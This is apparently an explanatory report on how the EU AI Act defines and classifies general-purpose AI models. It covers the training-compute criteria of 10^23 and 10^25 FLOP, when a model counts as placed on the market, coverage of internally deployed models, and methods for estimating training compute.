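# General-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act: capability threshold or compliance category?

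## What the AI Act regulates when it regulates a model

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the law concerns what people use AI for. The Commission's *AI Act* overview describes rules for "specific uses of AI" and four levels of risk. Uses at the highest level, such as social scoring, are banned outright. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. The two lower levels carry light duties or none.

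Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) differs in that it covers "general-purpose AI models", the kind of model behind ChatGPT and similar products, regardless of how they are used. It places duties on every provider of such a model, meaning the company or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", have further duties. The Act defines both classes by what a model can do, but in practice companies and officials sort models largely by how much computation was used to train them. It is therefore an open question whether the classes reflect ability or attach duties to facts that an official can easily check.

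### Models and systems

An AI model consists of its parameters, a very large set of numbers learned in training, and its architecture, the design that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. An AI system is the working product that someone builds around a model. In early 2023, for example, ChatGPT was a system built on the model GPT-3.5.

The Act defines "AI system" but never defines "AI model" in general, an omission that JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* calls surprising. The closest it comes is in a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, models are components of systems, and a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

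The wider literature does not distinguish models from systems much more clearly. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and these were least consistent about the boundary between the two. They propose counting the trained parameters and architecture as the model, and the interface and everything else as the system.

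A 2023 case shows why the boundary between model and service matters. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over how OpenAI had gathered and processed personal data for training. OpenAI added disclosures to the service, and the authority let it return. But the personal data may still have been embedded in the underlying model, where changes to the service could not remove it.

The Act regulates both AI models and the systems built on them. A chatbot that can serve many purposes is a "general-purpose AI system" and falls under the rules for systems, while the model inside it falls under Chapter V. Under Recital 97, a company that ships its model only inside its own app has still placed the model on the market and must meet the obligations for both the model and the app.

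### How models got a chapter of their own

The 2021 proposal came out of product safety law, in which a manufacturer states what a product is for and the safety rules start from that use. The AI Act's equivalent is "intended purpose", which *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, ties to the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose matters a great deal for high-risk systems, where the provider answers for uses it could reasonably foresee and the organisation using the system must stay within the intended use (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026).

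That arrangement makes sense for exam-scoring software, but much less for a language model, which can draft a contract, debug a program or answer a question about a rash. Its provider could not list all its uses. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* makes the same criticism with regard to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The problem became pressing in late 2022, when, according to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, ChatGPT's sudden popularity left EU lawmakers with a technology that their framework did not fit.

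Another argument for regulating the model itself concerns where the risk arises. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out that developers fix a model's capabilities when they train it, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all. If that is right, a regulator who looks only at applications has to find and correct the same fault repeatedly. Schwab and colleagues also discuss the analyst Anton Leicht, who doubts that jurisdictions without a leading developer can constrain the leading developers, and would rather see those jurisdictions govern how people deploy the models.

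The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament also had to agree on the text. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*, it added a new title for AI systems that people can use for many different purposes. The Council did not apply the high-risk rules to these systems directly. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Commission would instead carry out an impact assessment and then specify in an implementing act how the rules should apply.

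The draft definition of general-purpose AI systems was so loose that an ordinary speech recogniser could arguably qualify. It listed functions such as speech recognition, translation and question answering, and added that the system "may be used in a plurality of contexts". *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems* argued that the EU had to do more to distinguish general-purpose systems from other AI systems.

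The Parliament's text of June 2023 instead covered the underlying models, in a new article on "foundation models". A late 2023 note by the Council of the European Union compares the Council's Article 4b, on general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk ones, with the Parliament's Article 28b, on the models themselves. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and Sanchez, researchers at the Commission's in-house science service, concluded that the law should define a foundation model by its general-purpose capabilities and establish those through standardised evaluation.

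The final Act, dated 13 June 2024, uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which combines the Council's "general-purpose" with the Parliament's "model". The Act followed half of the researchers' advice. It bases the definition on capability but names no standard evaluation for determining whether a model has that capability.

### The two classes

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Such models are usually trained on large amounts of data, but the definition does not require this. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training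 content, though open-source releases are exempt from some of these requirements.

The upper class, systemic-risk models for short, is defined by "high-impact capabilities", which are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers of these models must meet all the obligations above and must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation among these risks.

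The Act defines generality as a property that a model has or lacks by itself, but it defines high-impact capability relative to other models, so the bar rises as the best models improve. Under a literal reading of the second definition, a model could drop out of the upper class without changing, because newer models had overtaken it.

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the upper class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it by an individual decision. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. For the lower class, the Commission uses a rougher guide of 10^23 operations combined with certain kinds of output.

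### Training compute

Training a model takes a great deal of arithmetic. For a language model, software runs a passage of text through the network, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this process on an enormous scale with more text. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step in that arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these steps, regardless of how fast they are performed.

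An AI chip of the generation in use when the Act passed performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second. One such chip would need more than 300 years to perform 10^25 operations, so developers run many thousands of them in parallel.

The total depends mainly on the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Compute grows roughly with the product of the two, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. More compute has usually meant more capability, mainly because a model with more parameters can store more of the patterns in its data, and more data contains more patterns to store. Over several generations of language models, developers found that prediction error fell fairly regularly as they scaled up both, and that skill at tasks such as translation and programming tended to improve as the error fell. The regularity is in the average error, so no one can use it to predict at what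 point a model will be able to do a particular thing, dangerous or otherwise.

Recital 111 of the AI Act describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, according to the state of the art when the Act took effect. EU lawmakers expected the threshold to need adjusting as algorithms and hardware improve. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and more efficient hardware lets more companies carry out a given number of operations.

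One advantage of compute over any test of ability is that developers budget it before training starts, when the finished model's abilities are still unknown. According to Recital 111, people may understand the full range of those abilities only after release.

### Capability thresholds, compliance categories and presumptions

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability that triggers a consequence when someone or something reaches it. A driving test applies one. The examiner passes or fails candidates on how they drive, regardless of how many lessons they took.

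A compliance category is a legal status that carries duties and depends on conditions anyone can check. An example is a road toll for vehicles above a certain weight. Legislators would presumably choose weight because it is related to road wear, but a haulier whose lorry is above the threshold must pay even after proving that this particular lorry causes little wear.

A rebuttable presumption falls between a capability threshold and a compliance category. Suppose a town wants to charge a fee to everyone who can drive. Testing everyone would cost too much, so the town presumes that anyone with more than a hundred hours of lessons can drive, and refunds those who prove they can't. A checkable fact about training triggers the presumption, but the fee is still meant for people who can drive, so evidence about ability can overturn the result.

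On paper, the 10^25 rule has this third form. How it works in practice depends on how often providers rebut the presumption and what evidence the Commission accepts. If the upper class is essentially a capability threshold, a mediocre model above the line is a mistake that the law ought to correct, and a dangerous model below it is a worse one. If the class is a compliance category, neither is a mistake. Both are expected results of a rule that is easy to apply, and the only question is whether that ease justifies them.

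### Which texts bind, and from when

The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without national legislation to implement it. Its articles and annexes are binding, as are delegated acts, which the Commission can use to change specified details without reopening the whole law. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the 10^25 figure this way when it no longer reflects the state of the art. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recitals help with interpretation but are not binding, and the Act's main account of how a model differs from a system is in a recital.

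The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 on these obligations are not binding either, but they are hard to ignore. The Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider who departs from them is relying on the Court to disagree with the Commission. The 10^23 figure for the lower class comes from these guidelines and is therefore an official interpretation of the law, whereas the figure for the upper class is part of the law itself.

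The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers may rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance, and those who do not must show compliance by other adequate means. Unlike a code, a harmonised standard gives providers who follow it a legal presumption of conformity with the duties it covers. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request.

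Chapter V began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers did not take effect then (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Its powers to demand information, require changes and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. That summer, an amending law called the AI Omnibus delayed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the start date for model enforcement (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

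Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Two equally capable models can therefore have deadlines two years apart because one reached the EU market in July 2025 and the other in August.

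## Deciding whether a model is covered

A company has duties under Chapter V if its model is general-purpose and it has placed that model on the EU market. Systemic-risk models are a subset of general-purpose models, so they must meet the first condition too. A model that can only play chess is outside Chapter V, however much compute its developer uses.

### The wording of Article 3(63)

The definition mainly requires that a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Both phrases describe what a model can do, but the Act gives no way of measuring either. It does not specify how to count tasks, so translation could be one task or a separate task for each pair of languages. "Competently" is also open to interpretation. A model that drafts contracts well nine times out of ten may be competent by the standards of a student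 exercise, but probably not by those of a law firm.

The rest of the definition excludes few models. It mentions training on large amounts of data through self-supervision, in which the data supply the correct answers, such as the next word in a passage of text. The definition introduces this method with "including where", so a model trained another way can still qualify. The model must also be suitable for building into a variety of downstream products, but almost any model that can perform many tasks meets that requirement. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model.

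Three recitals add some detail. Recital 97 repeats that the definition should be based on generality and competence at many tasks. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce content flexibly. Recital 98, the only one with a number, treats models with "at least a billion of parameters" as general if their developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale.

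Recital 98 uses a model's size, which a provider can measure, in place of its ability. But it does not specify how much data counts as a large amount. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* acknowledged this gap in April 2025. The recital also leaves open the status of models with fewer than a billion parameters, which may still qualify under the article itself.

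### Why the Commission chose compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of the tasks a model must be able to perform is "not feasible", because the capabilities and uses of these models vary so widely. The Commission also wanted conditions that are simple to check, since many companies have to work out whether the rules apply to them, including small ones that may never have dealt with the AI Office.

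Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, were another option. In the April draft, the European Commission called them "too immature" for reliable criteria. The final Guidelines omit this assessment, and a footnote allows for the use of benchmarks in future.

The Commission adopted an "indicative criterion" with two parts. A model should count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Language includes speech, and text includes computer code.

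The compute figure essentially restates Recital 98 in a different unit, since compute reflects both parameters and training data. According to the European Commission, developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. The figure therefore implies how much data counts as a large amount, which the recital does not specify.

The second part of the criterion is closer to a test of ability. The Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that work from text because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

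Officials call compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable approach at present. The draft described it as the best metric "for legal certainty". Legal certainty is a good reason to choose a number that companies can calculate, but it isn't evidence that the number reflects how general a model is.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

The April draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The AI Office based it on four widely used models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. Three were language models, trained with 3 × 10^21, 2 × 10^22 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the fourth was an image model trained with 1.2 × 10^23. The largest figure was 40 times the smallest, and 10^22 was a rough midpoint.

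The Commission explains the increase in a footnote to the Guidelines. Academic groups or research non-profits had trained some of the reference models purely for research, and the Commission decided that such models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. It removed the two models with the least compute and added six others.

That reason concerns who trained the models. Being built by a university does not make a model less general, and the Commission cites no new finding about what models above or below the threshold can do. One reasonable defence is that "a large amount of data" in Recital 98 should mean large by the standards of companies that sell models, which now train even small models on trillions of words. This defence treats the figure as a way of deciding which developers should have the duties, and it would make little sense as a correction to a measurement of generality.

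The final Guidelines also changed which types of output count. The draft criterion included text and images but not speech, so a speech model could be covered only if benchmarks showed that it matched text models in range and performance. The final criterion includes speech. The draft also gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that could probably avoid being covered, because coding was "a narrow set of tasks". The final Guidelines count code as text and drop the example, so the provider of a code-only model can no longer cite it.

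The July 2025 document approved the content of a draft, and the Commission reportedly adopted the final version on 19 November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. The criterion appears unchanged, since the Commission's 2026 questions and answers give the same compute figure and types of output and leave the same room for exceptions.

### How the Commission applies the criterion

The Guidelines contain one example of a model in scope, which is trained with 10^24 FLOP on a broad range of text from the internet and other sources. The European Commission concludes that it is likely a general-purpose model because it generates text, its training compute is ten times the threshold, and the breadth of its training data also suggests generality.

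Nine examples are out of scope. Eight of them also use 10^24 FLOP, and the ninth is a text model trained with 10^22 FLOP that cannot do many things competently. Both the criterion and the definition exclude that text model, as well as models that only play chess or video games or only simulate weather or other physical systems. The game and simulation models produce none of the listed types of output and can perform only a narrow set of tasks.

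In the other six examples, the criterion and the Commission's conclusion differ. A transcription model meets the criterion because it writes text and exceeds the compute threshold, but the Commission treats it as outside the definition because it can only turn speech into text. The Commission reaches the same conclusion for models that read text aloud, enlarge images, repair damaged images, compose songs or make sound effects. These are teaching examples, so six out of nine does not estimate how often the criterion fails in practice. The examples show that a judgement about breadth overrides the compute figure whenever the two conflict.

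The image examples do not quite fit the criterion in the final Guidelines. According to the Guidelines, a model that enlarges images meets the criterion because it "can generate images". But the criterion requires images generated from text, and an enlarger starts from another image. The example made sense in the April draft, where the presumption covered any model that generated images. The Commission excludes the model either way, but the discrepancy affects whether its provider has to argue for an exception.

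The Commission's different treatment of image and music models is also hard to explain by a general principle. It counts text-to-image models as potentially general because they can depict many different things. A music model that can write a lullaby, a film score and an advertising jingle also has varied output, yet the Commission's example treats composing music as narrow. That example applies only "if" the model can perform just a narrow set of tasks, so a provider still has to decide what counts as narrow.

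The sound-effects example comes closest to setting a standard of competence. That model can produce speech, but the speech does not stay consistent over a brief conversation, so the ability counts for little.

Models of other kinds of data, such as the protein model ESM3, do not meet the criterion for the same reason as weather models, even where their risks might be greater.

### Using the exception

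A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. Conversely, a model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose if it has generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

Chapter V has no procedure for claiming this exception. Providers must notify the Commission about systemic-risk models, but not about a model just above 10^23 FLOP. A provider that considers its model too narrow to be covered can act on that view, but will need to defend it if the AI Office asks.

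The European Commission does not prescribe what evidence would be enough. In the April draft, it suggested that a provider could point to the model's type of output or to features of the training data. For a transcription model, that may be nearly enough, because its design lets it do little else. A provider with a less obvious case would be wise to add test results showing that the model fails at tasks well outside its intended one.

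A mediocre chatbot would be much harder to exclude. Its provider would have to argue that the model attempts many tasks but performs too few of them competently, and the Act sets no minimum standard for this. According to the draft, a successful rebuttal was "unlikely" for a model trained on a broad range of text.

A provider has little to gain by volunteering that a small model below the compute threshold is unexpectedly general, since doing so brings duties. The AI Office would have to notice the model and then use the model's performance to argue that it is general, without an agreed test of generality.

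Providers can also apply the compute figure before they can test what a model does. According to the European Commission, they should estimate whether their model will be general-purpose before the main training run, when they have a compute budget but no finished model. Most providers therefore answer the question by calculating training compute, and the model's abilities matter only if someone later disputes the answer.

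### How well the line fits the models behind it

An annex to the Guidelines lists the eight unnamed models that the European Commission used to justify the 10^23 threshold. The last two columns below compare that threshold with the one-billion-parameter figure in Recital 98.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? | At least a billion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
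| A | Language | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | Yes |
| B | Image | 1 billion | About 10^23 | Borderline | Yes |
| C | Language | 600 million | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes | No |
| D | Language | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| E | Language | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| F | Language | 2.5 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| G | Language | 2.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| H | Language | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |

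Model A has the most parameters of the eight models but was trained with the least compute. It has more than six times as many parameters as model C, yet A falls below the compute threshold and C above it, because C's developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), compared with 3.3 trillion for A.

Recital 98 would seem to cover A, which has well over a billion parameters and a training set that most people would call large. It does not cover C, which has too few parameters. The criterion builds on this recital but gives the opposite result for both models, excluding A and covering C.

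Model B is so close to the threshold that whether it is covered depends on how fast the chips are assumed to have run. The April draft estimated 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming the chips ran at 56% of their maximum speed. The final annex assumes 50%, which gives roughly 1.08 × 10^23, and rounds the result to 10^23. Since the Guidelines accept estimates that are accurate to within 30%, a careful provider could place the model on either side of the threshold.

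The criterion may still sort A and C correctly, since more training data also improves a model and C might be the more general of the two. But the annex contains no test results for any of the eight. It is evidence of the resources developers put into training small models, but it doesn't show how general those models become. Finding out whether A or C is more general would require testing both on the same broad set of tasks.

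The looseness matters mainly to developers of small models. A language model trained with 10^25 FLOP is at a hundred times the lower threshold of 10^23, and no plausible error in the estimate would put it below that.

### Placing a model on the EU market

A provider has duties for a general-purpose model only once it places the model on the EU market. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), this happens when the provider first supplies the model for distribution or use there as part of a commercial activity, even for free. An open-source release can therefore count, although some of the duties then don't apply.

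How a model is supplied hardly affects whether it is covered. The European Commission lists several methods of supply, including software libraries, public download sites, physical copies, cloud services, copies installed on a customer's own machines, and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A model inside a chatbot or a phone app also counts. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, calls this rule a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction".

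The provider's location is irrelevant, and so is who did the technical work. If a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would decide case by case. A website that hosts someone else's model for download is not its provider, and neither is an employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market.

Suppose a Californian developer supplies a model to a Brazilian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market when the app goes on sale there, and the developer is normally the provider. The developer can avoid being the provider by excluding EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way". The Brazilian company then becomes the provider and must document and summarise the model's training, even though it did not train the model.

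The article's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of such work and confirms that the duties apply after release. Without this clarification, a very literal reading might exempt nearly every model, since developers experiment with all of them before release.

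A company's internal use of its own model is harder to classify. Under Recital 97, the duties do not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Guidelines turn this exclusion into a positive rule, under which internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the process is essential for such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU. The April draft did not include this case in its list of examples.

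On this reading, a bank that trains a general-purpose model and uses it to decide on loans has placed the model on the market, even if no customer sees it. The bank probably would not have done so if it used the model only to summarise internal meetings.

The Commission's rule goes further than the recital. The recital exempts some internal uses from the duties, but that does not establish that all other internal uses count as supply on a market, which the article still requires. The best argument for the Commission is that if no internal use counted as supply, the recital would have nothing to exempt. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether that argument is sufficient.

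### A powerful model that stays in the laboratory

This matters most for the leading developers. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. Suppose one of these companies trains such a model with far more than 10^25 FLOP and never sells access to it.

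Some uses are easy to classify. If the company only tests the model, Article 2(8) exempts it, as it does all research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. If the company uses the model to screen job applicants in its Dublin office, the Commission would treat the model as covered because it affects people's rights. If the model filters requests inside a chatbot sold in the EU, the duties apply because the model is part of a marketed product.

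The difficult case, and the most likely one, is a model that the company's own researchers use to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. Without this work, the company could still sell its current products, but perhaps not its next ones. The Guidelines do not define "essential". The European Commission's 2026 questions and answers state that internal use counts "at least if" it is essential for a product or service on the EU market or affects rights in the EU, which leaves room for other internal uses to count.

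In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written for a legal commentary on the EU's general-purpose AI rules, Pistillo (2025) calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model used only inside the company that developed it. The case against coverage starts from Article 2(1). The Act applies to AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, which includes using them within the company. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. If legislators chose that wording deliberately, the Act does not cover a model that never leaves the company.

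One reply is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition requires a commercial activity, and another EU regulation explicitly extends "commercial activity" to use in a trader's own business. Pistillo accepts that this reading removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. A court would want a good reason to treat two separately defined terms as nearly the same.

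He finds a second argument more persuasive. Researchers almost always use a model through a coding assistant or another tool, which is an AI system. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. If staff in an EU office use the company's internal coding assistant, that may therefore be enough to bring the model under Chapter V.

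However, the same recital excludes purely internal processes that are neither essential nor a threat to anyone's rights. The second argument may therefore make no difference for an ordinary general-purpose model, because the recital removes the duties it has just imposed.

For a systemic-risk model, the recital adds that such models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes this to mean that the internal-use exclusion does not apply to systemic-risk models. The examples in the 2025 Guidelines do not repeat that reading. Combined with Pistillo's argument about systems, the 2024 reading makes a fairly strong case that the laboratory's model is covered. But the case depends on sentences in a recital, and recitals cannot override the Act's articles, as Pistillo notes when discussing a different recital.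 The articles impose the duties on a "provider", and define a provider of a model as someone who places it on the market.

Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would produce an odd result, since the Act would still apply to internal systems built on weaker, narrower models. The anomaly is real but smaller than it sounds, because the rules for systems are demanding mainly for high-risk uses, and an internal coding assistant would rarely count as high-risk.

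A company might instead rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes research aimed at products from scientific research done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption could cover a small model trained to study how neural networks work, but not a model that speeds up development of the company's next product. He acknowledges that the comparison has limits, because some pure science, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, and research findings often end up in products. Still, a company would struggle to show that it developed its most capable general-purpose model specifically and solely for science.

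Whether an internal model is covered could depend as much on where it is used as on any of these arguments. If a developer restricted the model to staff in the United States, it is unclear whether that use would place it on the EU market. The argument from staff in an EU office would fail, but the Commission's rule on essential processes might still cover the model if the company's European products depended on it.

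The Act's drafters could have addressed internal use of models directly. California's Senate Bill 53, which Pistillo cites for comparison, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models.

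## Counting the compute, and deciding when a changed model is a new one

The provider of a covered model needs to know the model's training compute to tell whether the 10^25 presumption applies. A company that modifies someone else's model also needs this figure, because it must compare its own compute with the original total to tell whether it has become a provider too. Providers estimate the figure and report it themselves, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU has no independent technical means of checking it.

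### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission lets providers choose their own method and describes two common ones. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve.

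Suppose 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 65 days (about 5.6 million seconds) at 40% of their peak. The total is about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

U varies a lot between training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. H depends on the number format. A chip typically performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, so using lower precision doesn't reduce the total, though it saves time and money.

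The other method starts from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

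This shortcut leaves out the compute used to relate each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. The difference is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

The European Commission restricts the formula to "dense" transformers (the usual design for language models) that are large enough for the omission not to matter. Its definition of "large" looks like a mistake. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of input tokens, so a model that reads 131,000 tokens at once would need more than about 11,000 parameters. Every commercial language model has far more, so the Commission presumably meant the width of the model's layers.

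A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, and Erben and colleagues advise counting only those. If a 400-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model uses 40 billion parameters per token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below 10^25. A dense model of the same size would need ten times as much compute, which would put it above 10^25.

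### The 30% margin

The European Commission asks providers for a compute estimate that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They must also document their assumptions. The table applies the 30% margin to three hypothetical dense models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | 6 × P × D (FLOP) | Range within 30% (FLOP) | Position relative to 10^25 |
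|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^24 to 8.2 × 10^24 | Below |
| 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 | Range includes the line |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 | Above |

The provider of the 100-billion-parameter model would report a figure below the threshold, but the true total could be above it. The margin allows for an imprecise estimate but does not change the statutory threshold. If the provider's records later show 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the model was above the threshold all along. This uncertainty affects dense models with roughly 85 to 159 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens.

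In that range, the choice of method can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the hardware and design methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. If the hardware estimate for the 100-billion-parameter model were 1.4 times the design estimate of 9 × 10^24, it would be 1.26 × 10^25. A true total of exactly 10^25 would be within 30% of both. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates and taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), but the Commission accepts either one alone.

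The figures in the table also leave out training after pre-training, the long initial run on a large dataset. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on this later training. If the 100-billion-parameter model had the same share, its total would be about 1.1 × 10^25.

### What goes into the total

The Commission counts training compute in two ways. For models outside the systemic-risk class, it counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model belongs in that class, the provider must work out its cumulative compute, which covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The same model can therefore have a higher total for the 10^25 test than for the 10^23 test.

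The European Commission gives examples of what to count. It says that training methods change too quickly for a complete list to be feasible.

| Computation | In the cumulative total? | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Updates the parameters directly |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Updates the parameters directly |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the provider throws away |
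| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes | Covers merging, averaging and starting from existing weights |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | May be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No | Diagnoses the model without improving it |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | No | Helps only through what people learn |
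| Training a reward model, which scores answers during training | No | Only the training of the reward model is on the list |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | Applies whoever trained the parent |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Adds work for the chips but no capability |

If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, since it needed them to find those ten.

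Erben and colleagues advised leaving out the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. Anyone can store such data and train another model on it, much like human writing, and a company that buys it should not have a lower total than one that makes its own. They acknowledged that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission followed the recital but exempted public data, so the compute used to generate a dataset can drop out of the total when someone publishes it. A provider could reduce its count by publishing its data, but this would also give the data to its competitors.

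Merging can push the total in the other direction. Two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the threshold, but a model made by combining their weights has a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. Erben and colleagues note that a merged model's capabilities do not grow in proportion to its compute, so it might be only slightly better than either original.

The difference between the two counts could become important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the graded results. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero is far too narrow to fall under Chapter V, but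 a language model can also learn from its own attempts. For the 10^25 test, those attempts are most naturally treated as private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them counts. For the 10^23 test, it is unclear whether generating them contributes "directly" to updating the parameters.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate a more capable one, the teacher. The student may learn from text the teacher generated, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Developers use distillation to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of the larger model's ability.

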